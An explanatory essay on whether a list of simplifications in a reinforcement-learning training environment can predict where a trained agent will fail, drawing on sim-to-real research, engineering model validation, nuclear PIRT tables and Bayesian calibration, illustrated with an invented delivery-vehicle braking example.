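# Predicting where trained agents will fail from the simplifications in their training environments

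## Trained agents, simplified environments and the forecasting argument

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Real-world trials are slow and expensive, and some are dangerous, so developers mostly use simulators and other artificial settings, all of which leave something out. On the face of it, a developer who lists these omissions should be able to use them to predict where the finished program will fail. Engineers who assess computer models have worked on a closely related problem for decades, under the name of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ).

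Developers might train a small delivery vehicle's braking software to stop at a customer's gate, using a simulator in which the brakes act instantly. On the real vehicle, pressure in the brake lines takes a fraction of a second to build. The developers know this and write "no brake delay" in the simulator's documentation. Someone reading that note could reasonably guess that the vehicle will run into the gate, but the software may have learned to brake so early that the delay does no harm. Even if the guess is right, the reader can't tell from the note whether the accident will happen at one stop in five or one in fifty thousand.

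The example is invented, but in most simulators actions do take effect at once, while real mechanical parts add delay, as *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes having to add a response time to the simulator because the real car carried out each command later than the simulated one.

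### Agents, policies and rewards

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, here the software that works the brake. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number set by the developers' scoring rule. For the delivery vehicle, the scoring rule might subtract a little for every second and a great deal for touching the gate. The agent makes many thousands of simulated approaches, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favour actions that were followed by higher rewards. If the brakes act at once, the best policy under this scoring rule is to brake late and hard, since braking earlier wastes time.

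The usual mathematical description is the *Markov decision process*. In the account that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give of it, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. For the vehicle, a state is a pair of numbers, speed and distance to the gate, and an action is a brake pressure. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The agent's aim is the policy π with the highest expected total of rewards r,

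J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

All this rests on the *Markov property*, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A brake delay breaks that property. Suppose the vehicle is doing 8 metres per second, 12 metres from the gate. In the simulator, speed, distance and the current action are enough to predict what happens next. On the road, what happens next also depends on whether the policy called for the brakes a moment ago, because that command may still be on its way to the wheels. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) describes the standard repair, which is to add the most recent actions to the state. This works, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of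 the delay. The note "no brake delay" therefore means that the simulator has a wrong number in it and also that a policy given only speed and distance lacks information it needs to choose the right action.

Real agents often can't observe the full state of their environment. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in an office building where a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. If the robot acts only on its latest observation, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, so it needs some memory of what it has seen and done. The *partially observable* Markov decision process covers such cases by adding a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The delivery vehicle also needs this version, because its cameras can't show how worn its brake pads are. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*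 (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formalism for agents built on language models. The policy maps the whole history of observations, actions and rewards to probabilities for the next action, which may be a sentence or a call to a software tool.

### Training environments and deployment

A *training environment* is the simulator, software sandbox or set of tasks in which an agent acts and earns rewards while it learns. *Deployment* means the conditions in which people use the trained agent. A *simplification* is any way in which the training environment omits, idealises or fixes something that varies in deployment, whether or not the developers know about it. Simplifications can occur in the observations, actions, transitions or rewards. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these four categories to sort mismatches for both robots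 and software agents.

A *sandbox* is a software environment for training or testing, closed off from real users and systems. In a 2026 post for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews with people across the industry, Barber and Denain describe examples such as a code repository with a bug to fix, or a copy of Airbnb's website on which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. An automatic grader scores each attempt. AI companies buy these environments on a large scale. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on them over the following year.

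Situations that the training environment rarely or never produced are *out of distribution*. An example for the delivery vehicle is a firm press on the brake that has no effect for a third of a second. For a software agent, it may be a customer who writes in Chinese. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English. Models in these tests often picked the right tool but filled in its fields in the user's language, which the tool could not accept.

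The forecasting argument applies only to policies that are deployed after training in a simulator. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), a post by the reinforcement learning researcher Nan Jiang, distinguishes the "digital twin", which produces a policy for direct use in the real system, from the "vibe simulator", a crude model on which developers only rehearse their training procedure before repeating it with real data. Developers discard the policy trained in a vibe simulator, so there is no need to forecast its failures.

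How much such a policy loses on the way has a simple definition, which Liu and colleagues take over from Da and colleagues. The *sim-to-real gap* of a policy π is

G(π) = score of π in simulation − score of π in reality,

with the same measure applied in the same way on both sides. If the vehicle stops correctly in 99% of simulated approaches and 90% of real ones, the gap is 9 percentage points.

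The size of the gap between simulation and reality depends on how it is measured. In *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties*, Zaim, Daniel and colleagues (2026) trained a four-wheel-steering robot of about 100 kg to reach a target position and heading. In the training simulator, the wheels followed commands almost instantly. The researchers then tested the policy in a second simulator that also reproduced acceleration limits and delays. The success rate fell from 100% to 45% when they counted any stop within 15 cm of the target as a success, and from 98% to 25% when the tolerance was 10 cm. The same policy and the same omissions therefore gave a gap of 55 or 73 points, depending on the tolerance. Both gaps are between two simulators, with the more realistic one standing in for the real world. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which transferred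 a simulation-trained agent to a physical test platform, reports a gap of 11.6, but such a figure means little unless the reader knows its scale.

G(π) also does not identify causes. It is measured after the fact, and a small value may result from two errors that happen to cancel. Inferring anything about G(π) from a list of simplifications before deployment requires some theory of how models go wrong.

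### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

The most readily available theory comes from engineers who use computer models to predict how physical systems behave. The definitions here follow *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council.

*Verification* means checking how accurately the program solves the equations it is meant to solve. For the vehicle, this would mean checking that the simulated stopping distance under constant braking force matches the textbook formula.

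*Validation* means checking how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. One would drive the real vehicle on a test track, measure where it stops, and compare that with the model's prediction.

*Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far the model's answer may be from the truth and how much each source of uncertainty contributes. The result might be a range for the stopping distance that allows for unknown loads and tyre grip.

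A simulator without brake delay can pass verification, since its code correctly solves the equations of an instant brake. It fails validation only if somebody compares the right quantity. The committee insists that any claim about a model's accuracy refer to a specified *quantity of interest*, because a model can predict one quantity well and another poorly. The vehicle's simulator may predict how long a delivery round takes to within a minute and still be useless for predicting the vehicle's motion in the last two metres before the gate.

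The distinction between verification and validation also applies to sandboxes. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites are buggy, which is a verification problem. A clone that works exactly as designed but never times out has a validation problem, which debugging won't reveal.

The National Research Council recommends documenting every assumption and omitted factor, with its justification, and then assessing how sensitive the prediction is to the important ones. The note "no brake delay" follows the first part of this advice, but the forecasting argument also needs the second. Sensitivity is harder to assess for a trained agent than for a bridge or a reactor, because training fits the agent's policy to the simulator, including the simulator's errors.

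### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the hope that a list of simplifications can serve as a forecast rests on four claims about what the developers can do.

1. They can list the simplifications.
2. They know which of these deployment will violate, and how far the model is then wrong.
3. They can tell whether the policy relies on them.
4. They can estimate the resulting loss.

If all four premises hold, the developers can predict where the agent will fail. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are open to doubt, and each can be false even if the others are true.

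A list of simplifications can include only those that someone has noticed, so the forecasting argument at best covers failures that stem from listed simplifications. The National Research Council illustrates the danger with balls dropped from a height. If each drop is described only by the ball's density and radius and the height of the fall, two drops may look alike but differ in an important way, because the description omits the ball's surface texture. A short list may therefore mean either that the simulator is faithful or that the list's author missed some simplifications.

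If a driving simulator leaves out brake delay, a workshop can easily confirm and measure the delay in the real vehicle. It is harder to judge whether leaving out snow matters, because that depends on where the company sends the vehicle next winter. An error measured on dry tarmac also may not carry over to conditions that nobody has tested.

A policy *relies on* a simplification if its success falls when someone removes the simplification and keeps all else the same. This depends on the policy, so it can't be determined from the simulator's documentation alone. If the developers had also penalised rough stops to protect the parcels, the same simulator might have produced a vehicle that brakes early and gently enough to tolerate a delay. Zaim and colleagues make a similar distinction between tolerable and critical errors. A policy that keeps correcting its course can absorb small tracking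 errors, but other discrepancies make it fail. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a fragile policy for a heavy vehicle. The policy's commands jumped between extremes, which worked well in simulation but transferred poorly to the real machine.

During a brake delay, the vehicle travels a distance equal to its speed times the length of the delay before it begins to slow. The size of the loss over a year of deliveries also depends on how many approaches are fast and how much room the policy leaves. Other omissions from the training environment may add to the harm or offset it.

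### What a forecast can claim

"Where the agent will fail" can mean several things, and they make very different demands on the premises.

The least ambitious forecast *names a failure* without giving any magnitudes, for example that the vehicle will sometimes overrun its stopping point. It requires a listed simplification that does not hold in deployment and some reason to think that the policy relies on it.

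Another kind of forecast ranks failures, so that developers know what to repair first. They might predict that the missing brake delay will spoil more deliveries than the missing shadows in the simulated camera images. A ranking can be right even when every number behind it is wrong. Zaim and colleagues found that a policy trained without acceleration limits lost 55 points in the more realistic simulator at the 15 cm tolerance. A policy trained with the limits lost 4, and one that had the limits but issued its commands half as often lost 20. They conclude that coarse timing does less damage than a poor model of the actuators. Researchers also distinguish rank from absolute performance when they compare whole policies. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists a sim-to-real correlation coefficient among its measures. When it is near zero, simulated scores are of little use for predicting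 real ones. A high value would let a developer pick the better of two policies without knowing how well either will do on the road.

A forecast may also give the direction of an error. If the simulator omits brake delay, the real vehicle will overshoot its stopping point. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) supports this kind of reasoning with a real-vehicle test, in which a policy trained without a model of the actuators steered late and drove significantly slower than one trained with it. One could have predicted the late steering from the omission, but not whether it would lead to lost time or a crash. Some simplifications don't cause errors in a consistent direction. If the simulator fixes tyre grip at its average value, the vehicle will overshoot on some days and stop short on others.

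The most demanding forecast gives a *rate*, for instance that one approach in four hundred will end beyond the line. It needs all four premises in numerical form, plus the mix of speeds, loads and slopes that the vehicle will meet. A rate is easier to prove wrong than a forecast that only names the failure, because a single overrun in a year of deliveries is enough to confirm that the vehicle will "sometimes" overrun.

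That asymmetry affects how to test forecasts of any strength. The National Research Council recommends holdout tests, in which modellers set some measurements aside and predict them before looking at them. For agents, a developer would write the forecast down before deployment, then count the predicted failures that did not occur as well as those that did. Counting both matters because a developer who names forty possible failures will be right about a few of them whatever the simulator leaves out.

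## Listing what a training environment leaves out

Developers can easily list the simplifications they made on purpose, such as a brake that responds without delay. The first premise of the forecasting argument requires them to also list the ones they made unintentionally, and some kinds are much harder to notice than others.

### Kinds of simplification

One way to tell the kinds apart is to ask what a programmer would have to change to remove them.

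An *omission* is something the simulator has no variable for. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator without ambulances or fire engines. A car trained there keeps driving when it should pull over for one. To fix this, the programmer would have to add a new kind of vehicle and a rule about giving way to it.

An *idealisation* includes the variable but gives it a value that no real device reaches, such as zero error in a distance sensor. A *fixed value* is realistic but never changes, such as tyre grip that always matches a dry road. In use, an idealisation is always wrong, while a fixed value is wrong only when real conditions differ from it.

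In a *correlation that always holds in training*, two things vary, but only together. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) retells an old story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US military trained to spot tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so the network could succeed by detecting the time of day. Such correlations are hard to find by reading the simulator's code because each part looks right on its own.

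A *proxy reward* is a score that stands in for what the developers want. The delivery vehicle's score, for example, doesn't depend on whether the parcels arrive intact.

Finally, simulators use *artificial resets and time limits*. Each simulated approach might begin with cold brakes and end after thirty seconds. On a real round, the brakes are still warm from the last stop, and the vehicle may have to wait ten minutes behind a parked van.

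These kinds describe how a simulator departs from reality, while Liu and colleagues' four categories describe where, as in these examples.

| Where | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The simulator reports the full state; real sensors are noisy, late or blocked | Training requests are clean text; real ones contain typing errors or faulty speech transcripts |
| Action | Simulated commands take effect at once; real motors lag | Each training tool has a distinct name; real tool sets contain near-duplicates with poor descriptions |
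| Transition | The simulated friction differs from the real friction | Every training call succeeds; real calls time out or return half their data |
| Reward | The simulator rewards an action as if the robot had carried it out perfectly; a late or clumsy one has a different result | Only a correct answer counts in training; delays and fees also count in use |

A developer who checked each of the four categories for omissions, idealisations and fixed values would still miss the resets. An episode's starting conditions are not observations, actions, transitions or rewards, so the table has no row for the warm brakes.

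### How nuclear engineers and ecologists document their models

Nuclear engineers have a procedure for this job, the *phenomena identification and ranking table* (PIRT). A panel of experts lists everything that could plausibly happen in a given accident, then scores each item. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)*, published in 2007, divides the work into nine steps:

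1. State the issue.
2. Set the objectives of the exercise.
3. Specify the hardware and the accident scenario.
4. Choose the criteria for judging the outcome, such as fuel failure or the radiation dose to the public.
5. Review what is already known.
6. List the phenomena.
7. Rank each one's importance by its effect on the criteria.
8. Rank how well experts understand it.
9. Document the results.

Phenomena ranked high in importance but only low or medium in knowledge take priority. The eleven experts on this panel, who studied gas-cooled reactors, put eight major concerns in that group, including coolant that bypasses the channels where it should be cooling the fuel.

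In an earlier exercise, described in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, Hanson, Wilson and colleagues examined a burst coolant pipe in a reactor at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. They split the accident into two phases and scored the importance of items in each from 1 to 9. For the first two seconds or so, boiling in the fuel assemblies scored 9 and sound waves in the pump scored 2. The delay before the safety rods act, which is similar to the missing brake delay, scored 8. About 27% of the items scored 5 or more, and later analysis could concentrate on those. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is partly subjective, so they had three panels work independently before one of them merged the results.

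Ecologists and social scientists use a different kind of document for *agent-based models*, which simulate many individuals, such as animals or households, each following its own rules. Their standard format is the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details). *ODD 2020 Protocol* (2025), an online reprint of the official guidance, divides the three blocks into seven elements. An ODD description begins with the model's purpose, then says what the model contains and in what order things happen. It also covers, among other things, what the individuals can sense, what is random, and how each run starts. *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) revised the format, adding sections for the rationale behind the model and for its evaluation.

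For the delivery vehicle, the ODD heading on sensing would reveal that distance readings are perfect, and the heading on how runs start would reveal that the brakes are cold. An ODD description is much less likely to reveal an omission, because it describes what is in the model. A PIRT panel starts from the real plant instead. Hanson and colleagues point out that their tables apply whichever computer code an analyst later chooses, so the panel can name phenomena that a particular code lacks.

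Grimm and colleagues argue that ODD could be used for any type of simulation model, which would include training environments. Recent work on environments for software agents has focused on other problems. Li and colleagues find well-established ways to check that an environment works correctly, but little research on how faithful it is. Liu and colleagues call for shared libraries of disturbances, public leaderboards and version-controlled tool descriptions. These would standardise the tests agents face, but a developer could adopt all of them without writing down what an environment leaves out.

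### A short table for the delivery vehicle

A PIRT for the braking example might use a stop from 8 metres per second as its scenario and the distance travelled past the stopping point as its criterion. A rough calculation of stopping distance helps with the scores. A vehicle braking at the limit of its tyres from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the grip and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. From 8 metres per second, that is 4.7 metres with a grip of 0.7 and 8.2 metres with a grip of 0.4. The vehicle and the entries below are invented.

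| Simulator's assumption | Extra distance in reality | Importance | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes act at once | 2.7 m if the delay is a third of a second | High | High |
| Grip is always 0.7 | 3.5 m if it falls to 0.4 | High | Low |
| The vehicle is always empty | 0.9 m if it is 20% heavier and the braking force stays the same | Medium | High |
| The distance to the gate is exact | Unknown in low sun | High (disputed) | Low |
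| There is no air resistance | None; the real vehicle stops slightly sooner | Low | High |

The fourth row follows a rule from Hanson and colleagues, who gave a phenomenon the highest rank proposed for it when the panels could not agree. Grip and the distance sensor are the research priorities by the nuclear criterion. The brake delay matters about as much as grip, but the developers can measure it in an afternoon and add it to the simulator.

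The distances assume a policy that brakes at the last moment, and a more cautious policy would change the scores. Hanson and colleagues choose a specific reactor before they rank anything, because importance differs from one design to another. With a trained agent, the policy is part of the design, and it doesn't exist when the simulator is built. Developers can fill in the knowledge column before training, but they need to revisit the importance column for every new policy.

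### Jakobi's minimal simulations

In the 1990s Jakobi, then at the University of Sussex, proposed a three-step method that avoids listing everything a simulator gets wrong. Jakobi used simulated evolution to produce robot controllers, repeatedly keeping and varying the best-scoring neural networks, but the method applies equally to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

First, the developer chooses a *base set*, the few interactions between robot and world that are enough for the task, and models those. Everything else in the simulator is an *implementation aspect*, included only because the program needs some value. Second, the developer varies every implementation aspect randomly between trials, so that a controller depending on any of them scores badly. Third, the developer also varies the base set slightly, so that the controller can tolerate errors in the model.

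The variation has to occur between trials as well as within them. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added extra noise to every trial, and evolution produced controllers that exploited the noise and then failed on the real robot.

One test used a small wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot passed a light on its left or right and then had to turn to that side at the junction. Jakobi's simulator, about 300 lines of code, had no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program turned it by 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second corridor. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable, sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random.

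The evolved controller succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of those were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 cm. In a second experiment, a camera robot on an overhead frame had to steer towards a triangle rather than a square under disco lights. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials.

Jakobi's approach replaces an endless list with a short one, since the developer has to state only what the controller may depend on, not everything that is missing. The developer must still recognise the implementation aspects, which Jakobi admits can be "subtle and hard to spot". For example, the real camera gives a dark wall a brightness anywhere between 0 and 13, so a programmer who makes the simulation return 7 every time has added a regularity that the real wall lacks. Randomisation can also make a reliable controller harder to produce. In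 the triangle experiment, the network design from earlier work never produced one under so much variation, and Jakobi had to replace it.

The base set must also be sufficient for the task. It isn't in the driving simulator without ambulances, because the right action depends on something the simulator doesn't contain. Varying the colour of the other cars won't teach the policy to pull over for an ambulance.

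### What nobody thought of

The main objection to the first premise is that people can only list the simplifications they have thought of. One of the five failures in the triangle experiment happened while someone was polishing the robot's rails and Jakobi's body was blocking the lights, and it is hard to imagine anyone including the experimenter in a list of simplifications. Listing is even harder when the simulator is itself a trained neural network, because it contains choices that no programmer made. Using several independent panels helps only if at least one of them thinks of what the others missed.

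The agent's mistakes can be used to find what a training environment leaves out. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) extends the group's 2018 work on *blind spots*. An observation o is a blind spot if the policy's action π(o) is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks like o to the agent. For example, a policy trained without ambulances may see an ambulance and a big white car as the same thing.

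To find its blind spots, the agent needs feedback from a supervisor who sees the full situation and either corrects the agent as it acts or demonstrates the task. A single unacceptable action proves that an observation is a blind spot, but a hundred acceptable ones don't prove that it is safe, because the situation that makes the action wrong, such as an approaching ambulance, may not have come up yet. Demonstrations are also hard to interpret because the supervisor may act differently from the agent even when both actions are fine. A statistical procedure estimates how unreliable the feedback labels are and combines them to judge whether each observation is a blind spot. A classifier then extends these judgments to unlabelled observations, and the agent asks for help wherever the classifier predicts a blind spot.

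Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple video games. In one, the agent flies a bird between copper and steel pipes but cannot see which are which. The bird should fly low past the copper ones. With a supervisor who objected only to serious mistakes, an agent that never asked for help scored −316, and one that always asked scored 13. An agent that had learned from corrections scored −125 while asking 14% of the time. Another, which had learned from demonstrations and a review of every action on which it and the supervisor differed, scored −373, worse than never asking. The demonstrator had always flown low past copper pipes, so the agent had no labels for the dangerous heights and did not ask for help there.

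In the other game, the agent catches falling fruit. When a strict supervisor judged randomly chosen situations, the agent's classifier had an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. With corrections from the same supervisor, the score on new situations was 0.46. The higher score is of little practical use because, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues noted in 2018, people don't give feedback on random situations.

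These results come from a simulated supervisor, not from people. The method covers only features the agent doesn't perceive, and it assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as the size and colour of an ambulance. A small unmarked police car might have no such feature for the classifier to use.

The output shows where the policy errs, but someone still has to work out what is missing there. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) addresses part of this problem. Its method inferred from the behaviour of a simulated colour-blind agent that the agent could not see colour, and which colour it was assuming. When 30% of the agent's actions were random, a version that did not allow for noise reported blind spots the agent did not have.

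Discovering blind spots also requires feedback from the real world, or from something more realistic than the training simulator. Developers could collect this feedback during supervised trials and add what they find to the list before full deployment. If no ambulance appears during those trials, ambulances will still be missing from the list.

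## Model-form error: when the structure of the model is wrong

To satisfy the second premise, developers must know which of the listed simplifications deployment will violate and how large the simulator's error will then be. They can easily predict that deployment will violate the missing brake delay, because every real brake has a delay. Estimating the size of the error is harder, because developers usually adjust a simulator until it agrees with some measurements, and this can cancel the error in the conditions they measured but not in others.

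### Numerical error, parameter uncertainty and model-form error

Suppose the delivery vehicle's brakes, once engaged, slow it by 5 metres per second every second. A simulator that assumes the brakes engage instantly gives a stopping distance of v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. That distance can be wrong for three unrelated reasons.

*Numerical error* arises because a computer solves the model's equations only approximately. If the program moves the vehicle forward in steps of a tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step, it calculates a stopping distance of 41 metres from 20 metres per second. The exact solution is 40 metres. Steps of a hundredth of a second reduce the excess to 10 centimetres. Developers can find this error without testing a real vehicle.

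*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the value of a quantity that the model does contain, here a. Braking tests reduce it.

*Model-form error* comes from the structure of the model, and no choice of parameter values removes it. The missing delay is an example. The National Research Council gives another, the "artificial viscosity" that programmers often use in shock-wave simulations to imitate physical effects too small to calculate directly. It accurately reproduces flat shock waves in a single material, as intended, but fails in various ways when there are several materials or the wave is not flat.

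In 2012, according to the council, methods for dealing with model-form error were still "in their infancy" compared with those for uncertain parameters. PyUncertainNumber's *VV&UQ framework*, the guide to a software library, describes how engineers were still setting each other challenge problems in this area in 2026. The council does say that an analyst can sometimes turn a doubt about structure into a doubt about a parameter by adding the questionable term to the model and letting its size vary. For the brakes, the new parameter would be a delay of L seconds, and the old simulator would be the special case L = 0.

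### Fitting a simulator around a missing delay

If the real delay is 0.2 seconds, the vehicle's true stopping distance is

v²/(2a) + 0.2v, with a = 5.

The developers test the vehicle from 20 metres per second, and it stops in 44 metres, including the 4 it travels before the brakes take effect. Their simulator has no delay, so they can match the result only by lowering a from 5 to 4.55. With this change, the simulator gives the correct stopping distance only at 20 metres per second.

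| Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Fitted simulator (m) | Real vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 m later |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | 1 m later |
| 20 | 44 | 44 | as predicted |
| 30 | 96 | 99 | 3 m sooner |

A little algebra gives the general pattern. If the developers fit the simulator at speed v₀, the true distance exceeds the simulated one by

L · v · (1 − v/v₀).

Below the fitting speed v₀, the real vehicle stops later than the simulator predicts, and above v₀ it stops sooner. A reader who knew that the simulator had no brake delay but didn't know v₀ would expect the vehicle to overrun at every speed, and would be wrong about stops from above v₀. With both facts, the reader can predict the direction of the simulator's error on either side of v₀.

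To estimate the size of the error, the developers also need a bound on the delay, which is enough because the formula contains L but not a. If the brake manufacturer guarantees a delay between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, the simulated distance at 5 metres per second is too short by between 0.38 and 1.13 metres. The developers can calculate this without testing at low speed. If they can't bound the delay, they know only that stops from low speed will be longer than simulated.

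### The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation

Statisticians usually write this situation in a form that comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001):

observation = model(x, parameters) + discrepancy(x) + noise.

Here x stands for the test conditions, in this case the speed. The *model* term is the simulator's output at x when its parameters have their true values. The *discrepancy* is the difference between that output and reality, and it can vary with speed. The *noise* is measurement error, which changes each time someone repeats the test.

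*A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) explains that Kennedy and O'Hagan assume a nonzero discrepancy because any simulator rests on simplifications that do not match reality exactly. The discrepancy term therefore includes the effects of every simplification, whether or not it is on the developers' list.

Since nobody knows the discrepancy in advance, Kennedy and O'Hagan represent it with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. Before any tests, many smooth curves are possible. Each measurement rules some of them out, narrowing the range most at nearby values of x. The method estimates the parameters and the curve together, and its predictions include the remaining uncertainty about both.

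Its weakness is that measurements alone can't separate the parameters from the discrepancy. Two explanations of the braking tests show why:

- a = 5, with a discrepancy of 0.2v
- a = 4.55, with a discrepancy of 0.2v − 0.01v²

Both add up to the same stopping distance at every speed, so even a thousand perfect tests could not distinguish them, although only the first describes the real brakes. O'Hagan (2015) points out in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* that the same is true of any simulator. Whatever values the parameters take, some discrepancy curve makes up the difference between the simulator's output and reality.

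Discussants raised the problem when the 2001 paper appeared, according to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018). *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) lists many remedies, such as measuring several outputs at once or restricting the shape of the discrepancy, all of which add information or assumptions. Without them, the analyst's initial guess about the discrepancy can keep influencing the estimated parameters no matter how many tests are run.

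A developer who only wants to predict stopping distances at speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second, and has tests throughout that range, doesn't need to know which explanation is right. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the Kennedy-O'Hagan method as unstable for finding parameters but more robust for predicting the physical system's behaviour.

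### Predicting outside the tested range

The difficulty returns when deployment conditions go beyond those tested. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's *Learning about physical parameters* (2014) studied it with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. In the model, work is proportional to effort, but the machine loses some work to friction, and the share lost grows with effort. The true efficiency, which the machine approaches at very low effort, is 0.65.

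O'Hagan reports that an analyst who fits the frictionless model and ignores the discrepancy gets the wrong efficiency even with unlimited data. The estimate converges to 0.605 if the measured efforts lie between 0.1 and 2, and to 0.529 if they lie between 2 and 6. With 91 measurements in the higher range, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, which puts it about 17 standard deviations from the true value. More measurements in that range would shrink the standard deviation but leave the estimate near 0.529.

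Including a Gaussian-process discrepancy makes the stated uncertainty much wider and stops it from shrinking around the wrong value, though the estimate still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data are good and improve with more measurements, but more measurements don't help outside that range. With all the data at efforts below 4, the prediction at 6 is still acceptable, but predictions further out are worse. Far from the data, the analyst has no information about the discrepancy and is left with the fitted simulator.

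In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. The analyst ignores the model's discrepancy from reality and fits a slightly wrong model to 91 readings taken early on, while the object is still warming. The fitted model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the machine's true efficiency only when they used knowledge of the error to give the discrepancy a realistic form, zero at zero effort and increasingly negative as effort increased. Anyone who had written "no friction" in the model's documentation could have supplied that knowledge.

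The same applies to the brakes. If the developers know that a delay causes the discrepancy, they know it has the form L·v with L above zero, and they can rule out the alternative explanation with a = 4.55. Two tests are then enough to estimate both parameters. Stops of 44 metres from 20 metres per second and 12 metres from 10 fit only a = 5 and L = 0.2, and the corrected simulator is right at every speed in the table. The estimate is sensitive to measurement error, since a 10-centimetre mistake in the shorter distance shifts the delay by 0.02 seconds. It also depends on the delay being the only important omission. If the brakes also faded at high speed, the fading would distort the estimates of L and a from these two tests.

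A successful test just outside the fitted range offers limited reassurance about predictions further out. The National Research Council gives the example of engineers who want to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres but have only a 60-metre tower. Their model includes gravity but not air resistance. They estimate the strength of gravity from drops of up to 50 metres, and the model then predicts the 60-metre drop well. The council still finds it hard to say how much confidence the 100-metre prediction deserves. Air resistance has little effect on a bowling ball at these speeds but would matter for a basketball, and the engineers know this from physics rather than from the drop times.

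When only one condition varies, such as height or speed, it is easy to see when a prediction goes beyond the data. But braking also depends on load, slope, tyre wear, temperature and the state of the road. The council notes that with many conditions, almost any new case lies outside the region enclosed by a finite set of tests. For example, developers may have tested a full vehicle, a wet road and a steep hill separately, but never a full vehicle on a steep, wet hill.

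### Domain randomisation

In reinforcement learning, developers can cope with an inaccurate simulator by using *domain randomisation*. The program draws new parameter values for each training episode, so the policy has to do well across a range of them. Jakobi's variation between trials worked on a similar principle. Developers have since extended domain randomisation from robots to software agents that use tools.

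Suppose the developers keep their delay-free simulator but draw a at random between 4 and 6. At 20 metres per second, simulated stopping distances then range from 33 to 50 metres, which includes the true distance of 44. At 5 metres per second, they range from 2.1 to 3.1 metres, but the true distance is 3.5. The policy never trains on a stop from 5 metres per second that is as long as the real one, even though the range for a includes both the true value and the fitted one.

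The developers could widen the range. With a lower limit of 3.5, the longest simulated stop from 5 metres per second is 3.6 metres, which just covers the real vehicle's stopping distance. But the longest simulated stop from 20 metres per second becomes 57 metres. A policy that has to be safe in that case will start braking 13 metres earlier than the real vehicle needs to whenever it approaches at that speed.

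| What varies in training | Range at 20 m/s (true 44 m) | Range at 5 m/s (true 3.5 m) | Range at 2 m/s (true 0.8 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 4 to 6 | 33–50 m | 2.1–3.1 m | 0.33–0.50 m |
| a from 3.5 to 6 | 33–57 m | 2.1–3.6 m | 0.33–0.57 m |
| a from 4.5 to 5.5, delay from 0.1 to 0.3 s | 38–50 m | 2.8–4.3 m | 0.56–1.04 m |

Even the wider range fails when the vehicle approaches the gate at 2 metres per second. Covering that case would require a lower limit of 2.5, and the policy would then have to allow 80 metres for a stop from 20 metres per second. No lower limit above zero works at all speeds, because the delay accounts for a larger share of the stopping distance at lower speeds. Varying the delay itself covers all three speeds with narrower ranges, but developers can do that only if they have noticed that the delay is missing.

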